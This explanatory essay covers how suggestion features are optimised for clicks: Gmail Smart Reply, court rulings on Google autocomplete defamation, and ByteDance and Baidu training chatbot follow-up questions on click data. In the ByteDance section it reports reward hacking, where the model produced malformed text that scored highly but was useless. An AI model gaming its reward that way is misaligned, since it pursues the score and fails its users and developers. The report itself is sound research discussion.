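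Removing "I love you" mostly served the goal of suggesting replies that users would click, although it may look like a moral correction. Few people would have tapped that reply under a colleague's email. The network had been predicting what people write across all their correspondence, which was a poor guide to what they would pick in reply to one message.

Google's treatment of generic replies a year later supports this reading. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster system that had the opposite fault. Google trained it to distinguish the real reply to an email from randomly drawn wrong ones. Common replies often appeared among the wrong ones, so the model learned to avoid them. For an email asking whether someone had managed to print a document, it suggested "It's printed" and "I have printed it" rather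 than a plain yes or no.

The engineers now added a bonus for common replies:

final score = model's score + α × log P(reply)

P(reply) is how probable the reply is in general, and α sets the size of the bonus. Henderson and colleagues tuned α in experiments on live users. Without the bonus, people clicked on suggestions 67% as often as they had with the original system. The bonus raised this to 88%, and better training data and a redesigned model brought it to 104%. Google had penalised generic replies when its model overused them and rewarded them when its model underused them. Henderson and colleagues say they used the click-through rate as an approximation of usefulness.

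Google did withhold some predicted text in Smart Compose, a related feature that finishes sentences as the user types. In January 2018 a company scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?" The product manager, Paul Lambert, described the incident in a Reuters story that Global News published as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’* (2018). The team of about 15 tried several workarounds, but none was both free of bias and worthwhile, so it blocked gendered pronouns altogether. Google applied the same ban to Smart Reply.

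Suppose that four in five of the investors people write about are men. "Him" is then always the best guess, and it is right 80% of the time but wrong for every woman. Better prediction would not help unless the text revealed the person's gender. The ban removed less than 1% of Smart Compose's suggestions, a small loss for preventing a foreseeable mistake. According to Mashable, Google already had the ban in place when the feature launched in May 2018, before the public could complain.

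Not every such override has an ethical purpose. Google's banned list also covered slurs, tragic events and the names of its business rivals, and Reuters noted that avoiding embarrassment was good for Google's business. Still, the pronoun ban shows that designers can block some suggestions that users would probably choose while losing very little.

### What a count of taps leaves out

The most detailed criticism of these features came from a team mainly at Microsoft, which offers similar suggestions in Outlook. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) object that companies usually judge reply suggestions by how many of them users select. A reply that is fine for a sister may be wrong for a supervisor, and the count does not distinguish between the two. The researchers also complain that Google's engineers never explained what they meant by "high quality" or how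 they chose their criteria.

Robertson and colleagues began with click records from Outlook, covering 8.3 million displayed suggestions. Displayed replies were shorter and more positive than the full set of replies, and clicked replies were slightly shorter and more positive still. This fits the idea that selection favours short, cheerful replies, but the link with clicks was weak. One measure of positive wording had a correlation of only 0.08 with the click-through rate, and another had no significant correlation. The records also couldn't show whether a cheerful reply suited the email it was suggested for.

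The team then interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company. Many found suggestions handy for confirming arrangements or closing a conversation. They also described failures, such as "that's great news" in response to news of a death. One thought about half the suggestions seemed impolite because they were so curt. Another said that people don't usually refuse without giving a reason. This is a problem for the forced refusal in Smart Reply, because a bare "No, I can't" is an option many users would find rude.

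For the experiments, Robertson and colleagues wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies that illustrated seven kinds of problem:

- dissonant replies, such as "That's too bad" to news of good health
- confusing replies that do not fit the message
- impolite replies
- unprofessional replies, such as "Yup" to a request to resend an email
- excessively positive replies, such as "You are fantastic!" to a routine note
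- replies that assume someone's gender
- replies that depend on a particular culture, such as the Australian "She'll be right!"

More than 80% of the replies came from a major email provider's live suggestions, some slightly edited. The team varied whether the email appeared to come from a coworker, supervisor, sibling, parent, friend or mentor, and whether it had a greeting and a sign-off. 259 paid judges in North America gave 9,504 assessments.

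The judges considered dissonant replies the least appropriate, worse even than impolite ones. They corrected 70% of all the replies and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, often to say thanks or sorry. The relationship with the recipient had a modest effect. They would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. Greetings and sign-offs made almost no difference.

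These percentages don't measure how often real suggestions go wrong, because the researchers chose replies they expected to cause trouble. The judges were also imagining their relationships and may have been more sensitive than people clearing an inbox. The study's strength is identifying problems that simple measures miss. For example, judges gave the replies that assumed a gender fairly good scores, but objected to the assumption in more than 80 of their written explanations. A count of taps is even less likely than a rating scale to reveal such a problem.

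### Effects on the person who receives the reply

Robertson and colleagues asked people to imagine correspondence. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied real conversations instead, and found that suggested replies can be good for recipients. They recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each pair to agree on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether they would see suggestions from Google's system. Nobody knew whether their partner had them.

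On average, 14.3% of messages were suggested replies. People sent 10.2% more messages per minute when suggestions were available. The more suggested replies their partners used, the more cooperative they rated those partners and the closer they felt to them. They also wrote more positively, even in messages that weren't suggested replies.

People who like using suggestions may differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Hohenstein and colleagues avoided this by comparing people whose partners had been randomly given access to suggestions with people whose partners had not. They then scaled the difference by how much access had increased use. This makes it likely that the replies caused the warmer ratings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The true effect on cooperation could plausibly be anywhere from less than a fifth of the central estimate to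 nearly twice that estimate.

Suspicion had the opposite association. The more people *thought* their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative and more domineering they found the partner, regardless of actual use. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so the association does not prove that suspicion damages relationships. Someone who already finds a partner cold may be more likely to suspect them of using suggestions.

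A second experiment with 291 pairs tested whether the tone of the suggestions mattered. Both members of each pair received Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones, or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or positive suggestions did. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none. When the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment's finding that recipients' own words became warmer. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that people send many of the replies a designer offers them, and that the designer's choice of tone reaches the recipient through those replies.

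Both experiments involved strangers who chatted for about seven minutes and had no relationship to protect. A warm phrase that pleases a stranger may seem false to a close friend. The recipients also didn't know which messages were suggestions, and other research indicates that this matters. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted email writers less after learning that AI was involved, although people's stated views of AI did not always match their reactions. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) proposes that people treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

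Some of the benefit may therefore depend on the recipient not knowing that the reply was suggested. This hardly matters for "Sounds good", because the recipient wants to know whether the sender agrees, and the sender does. It matters more for an apology or condolences, where the recipient also values that the sender came up with the words.

### Suggested Replies in 2026

In January 2026 Google replaced Smart Replies with Suggested Replies, which use its Gemini models. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gmail drafts an answer in the user's style, and the user can revise it before sending. According to Google's help page, the replies can include details from other emails, such as flight times and hotel booking codes. Personal accounts need a paid plan for this personalised version.

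Personalisation could solve some of the problems that Robertson and colleagues found, since a model that has processed someone's past emails may learn that they never write "Yup" to their manager. Robertson and colleagues also warned that, because people write differently to different groups, a personalised model might carry a habit from one group to another. A reply that includes a flight time cannot come from a list of sentences approved in advance, so more now depends on the model and on whether the user reads the draft carefully. Users can see which emails Gmail drew on, and Google warns them that suggestions may be inaccurate or inappropriate. They can also report a bad suggestion from the window where they write the email, an option the recipient doesn't have.

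Google still cites uptake as a sign of success. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Google, 70% of business users of Help Me Write, a related tool for longer drafts, had taken its suggestion. This is a share of users, not drafts, so it might include someone who accepted one draft and rejected many others.

Avoiding these features altogether is harder than ignoring a single suggestion. In November 2026, Google extended Help Me Write and email summaries to all adult users of its work and school accounts and turned them on by default (Google, 2026). Users can turn them off, but *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail, and what you lose* (Ellis, 2026) found that Gmail has no single switch for Gemini and that turning it off also disables other features.

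### How far the option to ignore a suggestion helps

One of the people Robertson and colleagues interviewed defended suggested replies because "it doesn't force you to choose something". For the sender, this is mostly right. An unwanted "Sounds good!" takes only a glance to ignore, and Kannan and colleagues even thought it might be better to show suggestions slightly too often, because unused ones are so little trouble. The main exception is a suggestion that hurts to read. Someone who has just read about a death sees the cheerful reply before they can ignore it.

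The recipient depends on the sender to catch mistakes. Senders are better placed than Google's engineers to do this because they know their relationship with the recipient. In experiments by Robertson and colleagues, judges rejected or corrected most of the troublesome replies but would have sent more than a third unchanged. Some of those were harmless, and real senders have more reason than paid judges to get a message right. But they may also be in a hurry, which is when one-tap replies are most useful.

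Senders are least likely to catch a reply that is plausible but slightly wrong. Robertson and colleagues imagine someone who is asked "Could you work on this over the weekend?" and sees "Yes, absolutely" among the suggested replies. Tapping it may commit the sender to work they would have declined if writing their own answer. A suggestion of "him" for an unknown investor is similarly easy to miss. In such cases the sender's tap is innocent and foreseeable, like the clicks in the discussion of fire, so it does not relieve the designer of responsibility.

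Even so, the stakes are usually low. A recipient who is puzzled by a curt reply can ask what it meant, and the best experimental evidence suggests that recipients on average liked their partners more. Sensible precautions are also easy to take, and Google has adopted several. It offers a refusal alongside an acceptance, leaves out pronouns it would have to guess, and lets people edit a reply before sending it. Robertson and colleagues point out that instant messaging apps often send a suggestion on the first tap, which removes the sender's last chance to notice a mistake.

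A company that measures only how often users tap suggested replies would record a reply that offends its recipient as a success, just like one that pleases them. It can guard against this by asking recipients what they thought of the replies.

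## Google search autocomplete in court

Unlike a suggested reply, which goes to someone the sender has chosen to write to, a suggested search can affect a stranger, because people often search for names. Someone who types the name of a possible business partner and sees "fraud" after it may think less of that person without clicking on anything.

Autocomplete, the list of suggested endings under a half-typed search, reportedly began as an aid for people whose disabilities slowed their typing. *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions* (Karapapa and Borghi, 2015) reports that autocomplete had led to more than 25 lawsuits in more than ten jurisdictions by 2015. In these cases, Google's lawyers had to explain why a prediction should count as neutral, and judges had to respond to their arguments.

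### What autocomplete predicts

Google's autocomplete starts from what other people have searched for. Google explains that if someone types "best star trek", its systems look for common endings, such as "best star trek series". They also take into account the user's past searches, sudden interest in a topic, and language and location, so "driving test" brings up different places in California and Ontario. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* gives Google's estimate that the feature reduces typing by about 25%.

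Google says autocomplete is meant to help people finish a query they already had in mind. Karapapa and Borghi observe that some suggestions don't match what the user intended to search for and appeal to curiosity instead. A person who meant to look up a company's address may notice "fraud" and pick that, in which case Google's prediction was correct only because Google displayed it.

### The "only a prediction" defence

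Google says on its help page that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", although people might perceive some of them that way. Its lawyers argued this more fully in a French case that reached the Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest court for civil cases. They said that an insult has to express somebody's thought, and that nobody at Google had formed a view of the company whose name appeared beside the word for "crook". According to them, a program had found the words that people most often searched for together, and Google told users that the list was only an aid to searching. They added that nobody should be able to block such an aid just because it might lead to unpleasant remarks about them.

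A search is also different from an accusation. People may type a firm's name and "fraud" to find out whether the firm is honest.

Judges at the Higher Regional Court in Cologne gave the most careful version of the defence. They accepted that users might learn something from a suggestion, but only that other people had searched for these words together or that the words appeared on linked pages. The judges reasoned that this was true, and that people have to put up with true statements.

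Google also had a practical argument. Its lawyer in Hong Kong, Gerard McCoy, said the company could not manually monitor billions of searches (Carsten, 2014).

### Why the German court disagreed

The Cologne judges were ruling on a complaint from R.S., as the courts called him, the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he typed his name into Google and saw the suggested additions "Scientology" and "Betrug", German for fraud. He said he had no connection with Scientology, had committed no fraud, and could find no search result linking him to either. R.S. and his company obtained a temporary injunction, and the suggestions disappeared after the order reached Google's representative in Germany. Google refused to accept the order as final, so R.S. and his company sued, and lost twice in Cologne.

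Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned the Cologne ruling on 14 May 2013. According to the BGH's *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), users expect, or at least think it possible, that a suggested word is related to the name they typed. Google shows the combinations that people have searched for most often because it expects them to reflect real connections and so help the next user. The suggestions therefore conveyed that R.S. had some factual link to fraud or Scientology. Lay people may use "fraud" loosely, but they would at least take it to mean that R.S. had cheated someone.

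That argument uses the feature's main selling point against the defence. If past searches are helpful because they tend to reflect real connections, a user can reasonably infer one. The argument's weakness is the lack of evidence about what users actually infer. R.S. had submitted a survey and asked for an expert one, but the Cologne judges declined, reasoning that they were ordinary users themselves. The BGH cited no survey for its opposite view.

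The BGH also held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Users had typed the words, but Google's program had analysed their behaviour, joined the words to the name and offered the result. Google therefore could not rely on the legal protection for companies that only store other people's material.

This did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. Developing the software was legitimate business, Google had not set out to defame anyone, and a damaging combination arose only if users searched in certain ways. The BGH thought it could fault Google only for failing to take precautions that were possible and reasonable. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Filters might work for some material, such as child pornography, but could not prevent every violation of a person's rights. A search company therefore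 has to act once someone notifies it of a violation, and must prevent such violations in future.

The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had met that duty and whether it owed R.S. money. At that stage the BGH had to assume the accusations were false.

The distinction makes sense if one weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm, as the Hand formula does. Blocking a phrase is easy once somebody has reported it, but vetting every phrase about every person is not. However, if the duty begins only with a complaint, the victim suffers the harm done before then and may be slow to find out about it. Because predictions vary with location and search history, customers may see a suggestion that the person it names does not.

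### Rulings in France, Hong Kong and Australia

Five weeks later the Cour de cassation reached the opposite conclusion. Google had suggested "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("escroc" means "crook") to people who typed part of a French company's name, and a Paris appeal court had ordered it to remove the phrase and pay one euro in damages. The Cour de cassation annulled the order, holding that the process was purely automatic and its results "aléatoire" (random), so Google had not intended to say anything about the company or to give the words any meaning beyond helping with a search.

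The French word can mean random or merely unpredictable. If the judges meant random, they were wrong about the technology, since the suggestions depend on what people search for. If they meant that Google did not know which words would come up, they were probably right. The legal question was also different. The French claim was for public insult, in which intention matters, while R.S. could seek an order against Google without proving fault. Google could mean nothing by a suggestion and readers could still take it to mean something.

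In 2012 the French court held that Google must stop suggesting "Torrent", "Megaupload" and "Rapidshare" to people who typed musicians' names, even though users could easily get round the measure. The court's reason, according to WILMap's *Syndicat National des Producteurs de Music (SNEP) v. Google France*, was that the words directed users towards illegal downloads. A suggestion can steer people without accusing anyone or asserting anything, so the "only a prediction" defence does not cover every kind of harm.

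Hong Kong businessman Albert Yeung sued Google because it suggested "triad" and the names of triad gangs after his name (South China Morning Post, *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*). Google argued that it was a neutral tool and that the suggestions accurately represented what users did. In *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), Deputy Judge Marlene Ng of the Hong Kong Court of First Instance answered that Google does more than pass on old searches. Its algorithms measure how popular past terms are, then "aggregate and reconstitute" them into a few keywords. Ng held only that Yeung had a good arguable case, and she gave Google permission to appeal because courts in other countries disagreed.

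Judges in the Australian state of Victoria had stopped a similar claim by Michael Trkulja at an early stage. When someone typed "michael trk", Google had suggested "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja melbourne underworld crime". The Victorian Court of Appeal thought a reasonable person would recognise these as other users' searches and not as a statement by Google, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

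In *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018), the High Court of Australia revived Trkulja's defamation claim against Google. Defamation law assumes an ordinary reader who is "prone to a degree of loose thinking", and the High Court noted that users may vary greatly in how well they understand where predictions come from. The lower court had relied on Google's own evidence, which Trkulja had had no chance to test. The High Court held that a jury could reasonably find that the search results had a defamatory meaning, and that the answer might depend on evidence about real users. It did not decide whether Google had defamed him. This seems better than the approach in Germany, where two courts reached opposite conclusions about users without such evidence.

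Australian law also has a defence for those who spread a defamatory statement innocently. MSI Global's *Protecting your business' online* explains that, where this defence applies, a search company is not liable until the person concerned has given specific notice and the company has had reasonable time to respond. In practice this is close to the German duty.

### What Google removes

Google now withholds many predictions that users might well choose. It has general bans on dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, violent and vulgar predictions and on terrorist content, and four rules specific to autocomplete:

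- On elections, it removes predictions that seem to support or oppose a politician or party, or to make a claim about participation in the vote or its integrity.
- On health, it removes claims that could be medically hazardous.
- On named individuals, it removes sensitive or potentially disparaging terms.
- On serious wrongdoing, it removes accusations against people or groups that lack well-established or expert evidence.

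Google also tries not to show predictions that would lead to little reliable information, such as rumours after a major news event. It may make exceptions, for instance where a prediction helps people understand current events. Automated systems screen predictions first, and staff remove violations that get through, along with close variations.

The policy on names dates from 2016. Google says it wants to ensure that people "aren't potentially forming an impression about others solely off predictions". This concern is very close to the BGH's view of how users treat predictions.

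These removals do not fit the claim that autocomplete merely reflects users. If "fraud" is the most common ending for a name and Google hides it, the list reflects Google's judgement about what people should see. The Paris appeal court had used Google's existing filters against it, and Ng was not persuaded that the company's ability to edit suggestions was irrelevant. In the French case, Google's lawyers replied that blocking some words does not turn the others into insults. That seems right, but Google is still responsible for choosing which words to block.

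Google's more modest defence is that hiding a suggestion withholds only a shortcut. Anyone can still type the whole query and get the same results. This is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but Google can't also claim that suggestions have no effect of their own, because then it would have no reason to hide any.

In the United States, Google's supporters have argued nearly the opposite. Karapapa and Borghi describe a 2012 white paper, commissioned by Google, in which Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk argued that search results express editorial judgement and therefore deserve constitutional protection as speech. Karapapa and Borghi doubt that this reasoning extends to autocomplete, because Google does not endorse the searches it processes. Google has not strictly contradicted itself, since the white paper was about results and the legal questions differ between the two legal systems.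 But if Google exercises editorial judgement, it can hardly say that it only reflects what users search for.

Google's policy protects people more than the BGH required. The German ruling depended on the accusations being false, while Google's rule on names also covers disparaging terms that are true. Google admits that its caution about names may block some acceptable predictions. Someone checking on a convicted fraudster could miss a useful prediction, although they can still type the word themselves. Companies seem to get less protection because the rule on names covers only individuals, but the rule on serious wrongdoing may help them.

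*Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports a test by AlgorithmWatch in which search engines still displayed false and disparaging suggestions despite the rules. Phone users can report a prediction by pressing and holding it, though Google warns that it might not remove reported predictions. *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026) describes a study whose participants all agreed that such reporting tools are hard to find. They also wanted Google to explain its decisions. A duty to act once notified does little for people who do not know how to report a suggestion.

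### Effects on searches and beliefs

The psychologist Robert Epstein, a prominent critic of Google, has done some of the most direct research on whether suggestions change what people search for. For *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* (2017), he ran several experiments, each with about 300 people from across the United States. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, by Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), reported that negative suggestions drew far more clicks than neutral ones.

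If that holds for real searches, critics of click-based ranking have evidence that the most harmful suggestions can also attract the most clicks. But clicking on "fraud" may show only that people are curious or careful. Epstein and colleagues described the claim that such clicks change opinions as speculation. The research appeared in white papers from Epstein's own institute, and a fuller paper on the effect was still awaiting publication when Epstein (2023) testified to the US Senate.

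In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that narrow searches limit how far people revise their beliefs. A suggestion that narrows a query might have the same effect, but their study did not test autocomplete.

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested how 122 Spanish speakers, recruited online, judged biased suggestions. The main questionnaire had 20 gender-biased statements taken from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and 20 well-established facts written by people, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5. In one version the researchers told them that some statements came from AI, and in the other they didn't mention the source. Some participants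 completed both versions, five days apart.

When participants had no information about the source, they gave the biased statements a median rating of 3 (neutral) and the facts a median of 4. Among the 58 people who completed both versions, the AI label did not significantly change the ratings of the biased statements, whose median stayed at 3, or the time people spent on them (2.93 seconds without the label and 2.97 with it). Participants spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the human-written facts when they knew that some statements came from AI.

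Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI content less closely than human writing. The results do not clearly support this, since people agreed less with the autocomplete statements whether or not they saw a label. The two sets of statements also differed in truth and wording, not only in source. More importantly, the experiment did not measure beliefs before and after people saw a suggestion, or compare those people with others who saw none. It indicates that a label saying "some of this is AI" does little to change people's judgements, but it does not show whether autocomplete spreads stereotypes. Experiments on AI writing suggestions have tested changes in opinion more directly.

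### How showing a suggestion makes it popular

In 2010 a Paris court identified a different problem, which is that suggestions attract curious users, whose searches then influence the algorithm. Karapapa and Borghi report that the court called this a "snowball effect". Inforrm's *Google found liable for defamation by French court* (2010) recounts that the case concerned a man convicted of corrupting a minor, whose name Google linked to "rapist", "Satanist" and "prison". The court was responding to Google's argument that the process was automatic. An appeal court later reversed the ruling, but the reversal does not affect the observation about feedback.

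Computer scientists have described the same problem. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) warns of a "destructive feedback loop" in systems that learn from past queries. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) explains that suggestions draw on both what people type and which suggestions they pick, citing Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, as an example.

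Suppose a search engine suggests a word after a name if at least 3% of the people who type the name search for the two together. Normally, 1% would add "fraud" unprompted. A false rumour briefly raises this to 4%, and the engine begins to suggest the word. Another 5% then select it because they are curious.

| Period | Search for it unprompted | Pick it only because they see it | Total | Does the engine show it next? |
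| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rumour | 1% | 0% | 1% | No |
| Start of the rumour | 4% | 0% | 4% | Yes |
| After the rumour | 1% | 5% | 6% | Yes |

The suggestion now outlives the rumour. More generally, let s be the share who would search for the phrase unprompted, k the extra share who pick it because they see it, and T the threshold for showing it. A phrase can keep itself on the list, though it could not have got there on its own, whenever

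s < T < s + k

In the example, 3% is between 1% and 6%. If negative suggestions do draw more clicks, k is larger for them, and they are more likely to persist than harmless ones.

This is a serious problem for the Cologne version of the defence. People do still search for the name together with "fraud", but five in six of them do so because the search engine suggested it, so the list partly reflects its own influence on what people search for.

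A lawsuit can also add to the feedback loop between searches and predictions. By the time of Trkulja's case, Google's predictions for his name included "michael trkulja v google" alongside the ones about crime.

Removing a reported phrase breaks the loop only for that phrase. A search company could also weaken the loop for every phrase by giving less weight to searches that began with a click on a suggestion. To set that weight, it could hide suggestions from a small random group of users and record what they search for without prompting. The defence relies on the assumption that suggestions already reflect such searches.

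## Chatbot follow-up questions trained to be clicked

A chatbot's suggested follow-up questions usually appear as buttons under an answer, and tapping one sends it as if the user had typed it. Autocomplete mostly suggests searches that people have already made, but a chatbot can write a new question for each conversation, and its developer can train it to write the kind that people click.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has described in detail how it trained this feature for its chatbot Cici. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, give the aim as a formula. For each conversation h, the model writes three questions, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and its training should

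maximise the average, over conversations h, of P(the user clicks s₁, s₂ or s₃ | h)

This is the expected click-through rate of the set. The formula has no other term, so a click that wastes the user's time counts as much as one that solves their problem.

### From a prompt to a reward

Before launch, ByteDance had no clicks to learn from, so its engineers began by prompting a general language model for questions that would settle what the user wanted to know or take the conversation somewhere valuable. They also told it to avoid factual errors, repeated questions, assumptions about the user's opinions and suggestions the assistant could not carry out, such as making a video. The initial standard of quality therefore did not come from clicks, although the engineers revised the prompt as live data came in.

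The next stage was fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. A click on one suggestion is not evidence about the two shown beside it, so the engineers trained a large "teacher" model on clicked questions alone and used it to write many candidates for each conversation. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest into threes and trained Cici's cheaper model on these sets. CTR rose by 24.7% with the teacher's examples, compared with 11.3% when they skipped the teacher and treated all three displayed questions as good examples whenever a user had clicked one.

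Copying clicked questions has a limit, because people often click a good-enough question when a better one was possible. In its third stage, ByteDance trained a reward model on 950,000 pairs of questions collected over seven weeks. Each pair had one question that a user clicked and one that the same user ignored.

A standard reward model gives each suggestion a single score. ByteDance's version gives a score μ and an uncertainty σ, because the same person might choose differently on another day. The probability that a user prefers suggestion w to suggestion l is then approximately

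P(w preferred to l) ≈ sigmoid( (μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_w² + σ_l²)) )

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If w scores one point higher than l and each has an uncertainty of 1, the formula gives w a 68% chance of being preferred. If each has an uncertainty of 3, the chance falls to 59%.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote sets of questions, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring questions more likely. Yin and colleagues found the click-trained score "far from sufficient" on its own, so they added scores from two other language models and rewards for brevity, for variety among the three questions, for using the user's language and for offering no questions in unsafe contexts. They first calculated a weight for each reward, then adjusted the weights by hand whenever one reward fell during training, so people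 decided how much each reward should count, as with X's feed.

### The habit of clicking the first option

Users tend to click whatever comes first. Suppose three suggestions are equally good, and 30% of the people who click always take the top one without reading further, while the rest choose evenly. The top suggestion then gets about 53% of the clicks and the others about 23% each. A reward model trained on those clicks would learn to favour whatever the system happened to put on top.

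ByteDance's engineers dealt with this by discarding every case in which the user clicked the first suggestion. If someone clicked a later one, they counted it as the winner and an earlier one as the loser, since the user had probably seen the earlier one and passed over it. This may overcorrect, because the top suggestion can never win. If the system usually puts the most obvious question on top, the reward model could learn to score obvious questions low. The Chinese search company Baidu takes a milder approach for its assistant. Its engineers give their model the position of each suggestion as an input, so that it can learn how much of a suggestion's success came from its position.

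These corrections help to predict clicks, so they are consistent with the objective. But they complicate the claim that the designer only reflects what users choose. Users did click the first option, but the engineers decided that many of those clicks were poor evidence of what people wanted. Anyone who trains on clicks has to make a decision like this.

### Clicks and usefulness rose together

ByteDance tested each version of the feature for a week on 5% of Cici's traffic. It measured usefulness separately, using an OpenAI model to count how many of the three suggestions were useful in each of 100 conversations. Six human experts reviewed the counts. The usefulness column below gives the total difference from the baseline across those conversations.

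| Version | Change in CTR | Usefulness | Correctly withheld suggestions in unsafe contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on clicks | +24.7% | +39 | 88.0% |
| Fine-tuned again on suggestions that a standard reward model scored highly | +30.4% | +65 | 87.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | +31.2% | +74 | 91.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model with uncertainty | +34.0% | +80 | 90.5% |

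The CTR figures are relative to the baseline. A usefulness score of +80 means that each set of three contained, on average, 0.8 more useful questions than the baseline's.

Most of the later gain in usefulness depended on the click-trained reward model. When the engineers removed it and kept all the other rewards, usefulness came to +44, barely above the +39 that fine-tuning had already achieved. Learning from clicks made the suggestions considerably better by the raters' standard, which is good evidence for the defence that clicks are a practical guide to what people want, at least when designers combine them with other checks.

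### What the click objective left out

If Cici shows no suggestions, nobody can click one, so maximising CTR alone would always favour offering something, even to a person asking about something dangerous. Yin and colleagues therefore penalised the model for making any suggestion in a context they had labelled unsafe. In a test of 200 such contexts, the baseline correctly offered nothing in 151 and the final version in 181. Most of the improvement came during fine-tuning, which included 3,000 examples of when to offer nothing. The engineers gave up any clicks those suggestions might have earned, which maximising CTR alone could not justify.

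Training rewarded Cici's model for producing exactly three suggestions in ordinary conversations, and raters treated fewer than three as a fault. A user who already has what they came for therefore still sees three suggestions for continuing. Gmail, by contrast, offered replies under only about 11% of messages.

Training against a learned score also produced a failure that benefited nobody. The reward model had learned only from suggestions that earlier versions of the system wrote, so its scores became less reliable as the writing changed. It identified the clicked question in about 68% of pairs from the usual system, but in only 59% of pairs from a version tuned to score well. Guessing would get 50%. ByteDance guarded against this by penalising text that the earlier system would have been unlikely to write. When engineers removed the penalty, the model sometimes produced malformed text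 that scored highly but was useless as a suggestion, a failure known as reward hacking, and usefulness fell from +80 to +40.

Few people would tap on malformed text, so that failure probably reduced clicks too. Another weakness is more relevant to the ethics of clicks because it came from users' real behaviour. The reward model gave good scores to stock phrases such as "Make it more engaging", whether the user had asked for ten questions about computers or an oath in Tagalog. For the computer request, it gave 2.56 to the broken fragment "it more specific to a particular type of computer" and only 0.14 to "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" Yin and colleagues say these patterns reflect common preferences in Cici's data. People often click "Make it more…", perhaps because it is quick and rarely does harm. A system that followed those clicks too closely could offer everyone the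 same few phrases, as Gmail's did when it suggested "I love you" under almost any email.

### Raw clicks and predicted clicks at Baidu

Baidu's engineers pursued the same objective and published two accounts of the results. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares training on users' actual clicks with training on a model's estimate of each suggestion's CTR. Both kinds of training used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred output more likely and a rejected one less likely. The table gives the results for follow-up questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored relevance and diversity from 0 to 100.

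| Training | Change in CTR | Relevance | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Actual clicks | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Predicted CTR | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Predicted CTR with a reward for diversity (full system) | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

Training on actual clicks had mixed results. Fine-tuning only on clicked questions raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 4.6%, while three methods that also learned from ignored questions lowered it by between 1.4% and 1.7%. Most of the methods produced small gains on another feature, which suggests ways to revise a piece of writing. Training on predicted CTR worked better than training on actual clicks with every method on both features.

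A model can learn more from a prediction built from clicks than from the clicks themselves, because one click is mostly luck. In the first invented example, users click suggestion A 12% of the time and B 8%. If both appear together and users click each independently, then when someone clicks exactly one, it is A in 61% of cases and B in 39%. A model that learns from individual choices gets the order wrong in that 39%. A predictor averages over a very large number of displays and can recover the underlying rates.

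The predictor removes much of the luck, but it does not make clicks a better measure of what the user would want on reflection. If A gets more clicks than B but people regret clicking on it more often, a better estimate of click-through rate will only put A first more reliably.

Rewarding predicted CTR also made the suggestions repetitive, because questions that attract clicks tend to resemble one another. To counter this, the engineers rewarded diversity as well, and CTR rose further. They tried several weights for this reward and chose the one that gave the highest CTR. A weight ten times larger would have made the suggestions very slightly more varied and reduced the CTR gain by about one percentage point. The diversity reward therefore shows that a varied list gets more clicks, as Google had already found in Gmail, but not that CTR was the wrong aim.

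Baidu's earlier work showed a clearer conflict between clicks and quality. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that high predicted CTR was associated with longer questions and with sets of questions that overlapped in meaning. Filtering out the overlaps lowered predicted CTR slightly but made the questions in each set much more distinct. Baidu kept the filter, so in this case its engineers chose a better list over slightly more predicted clicks.

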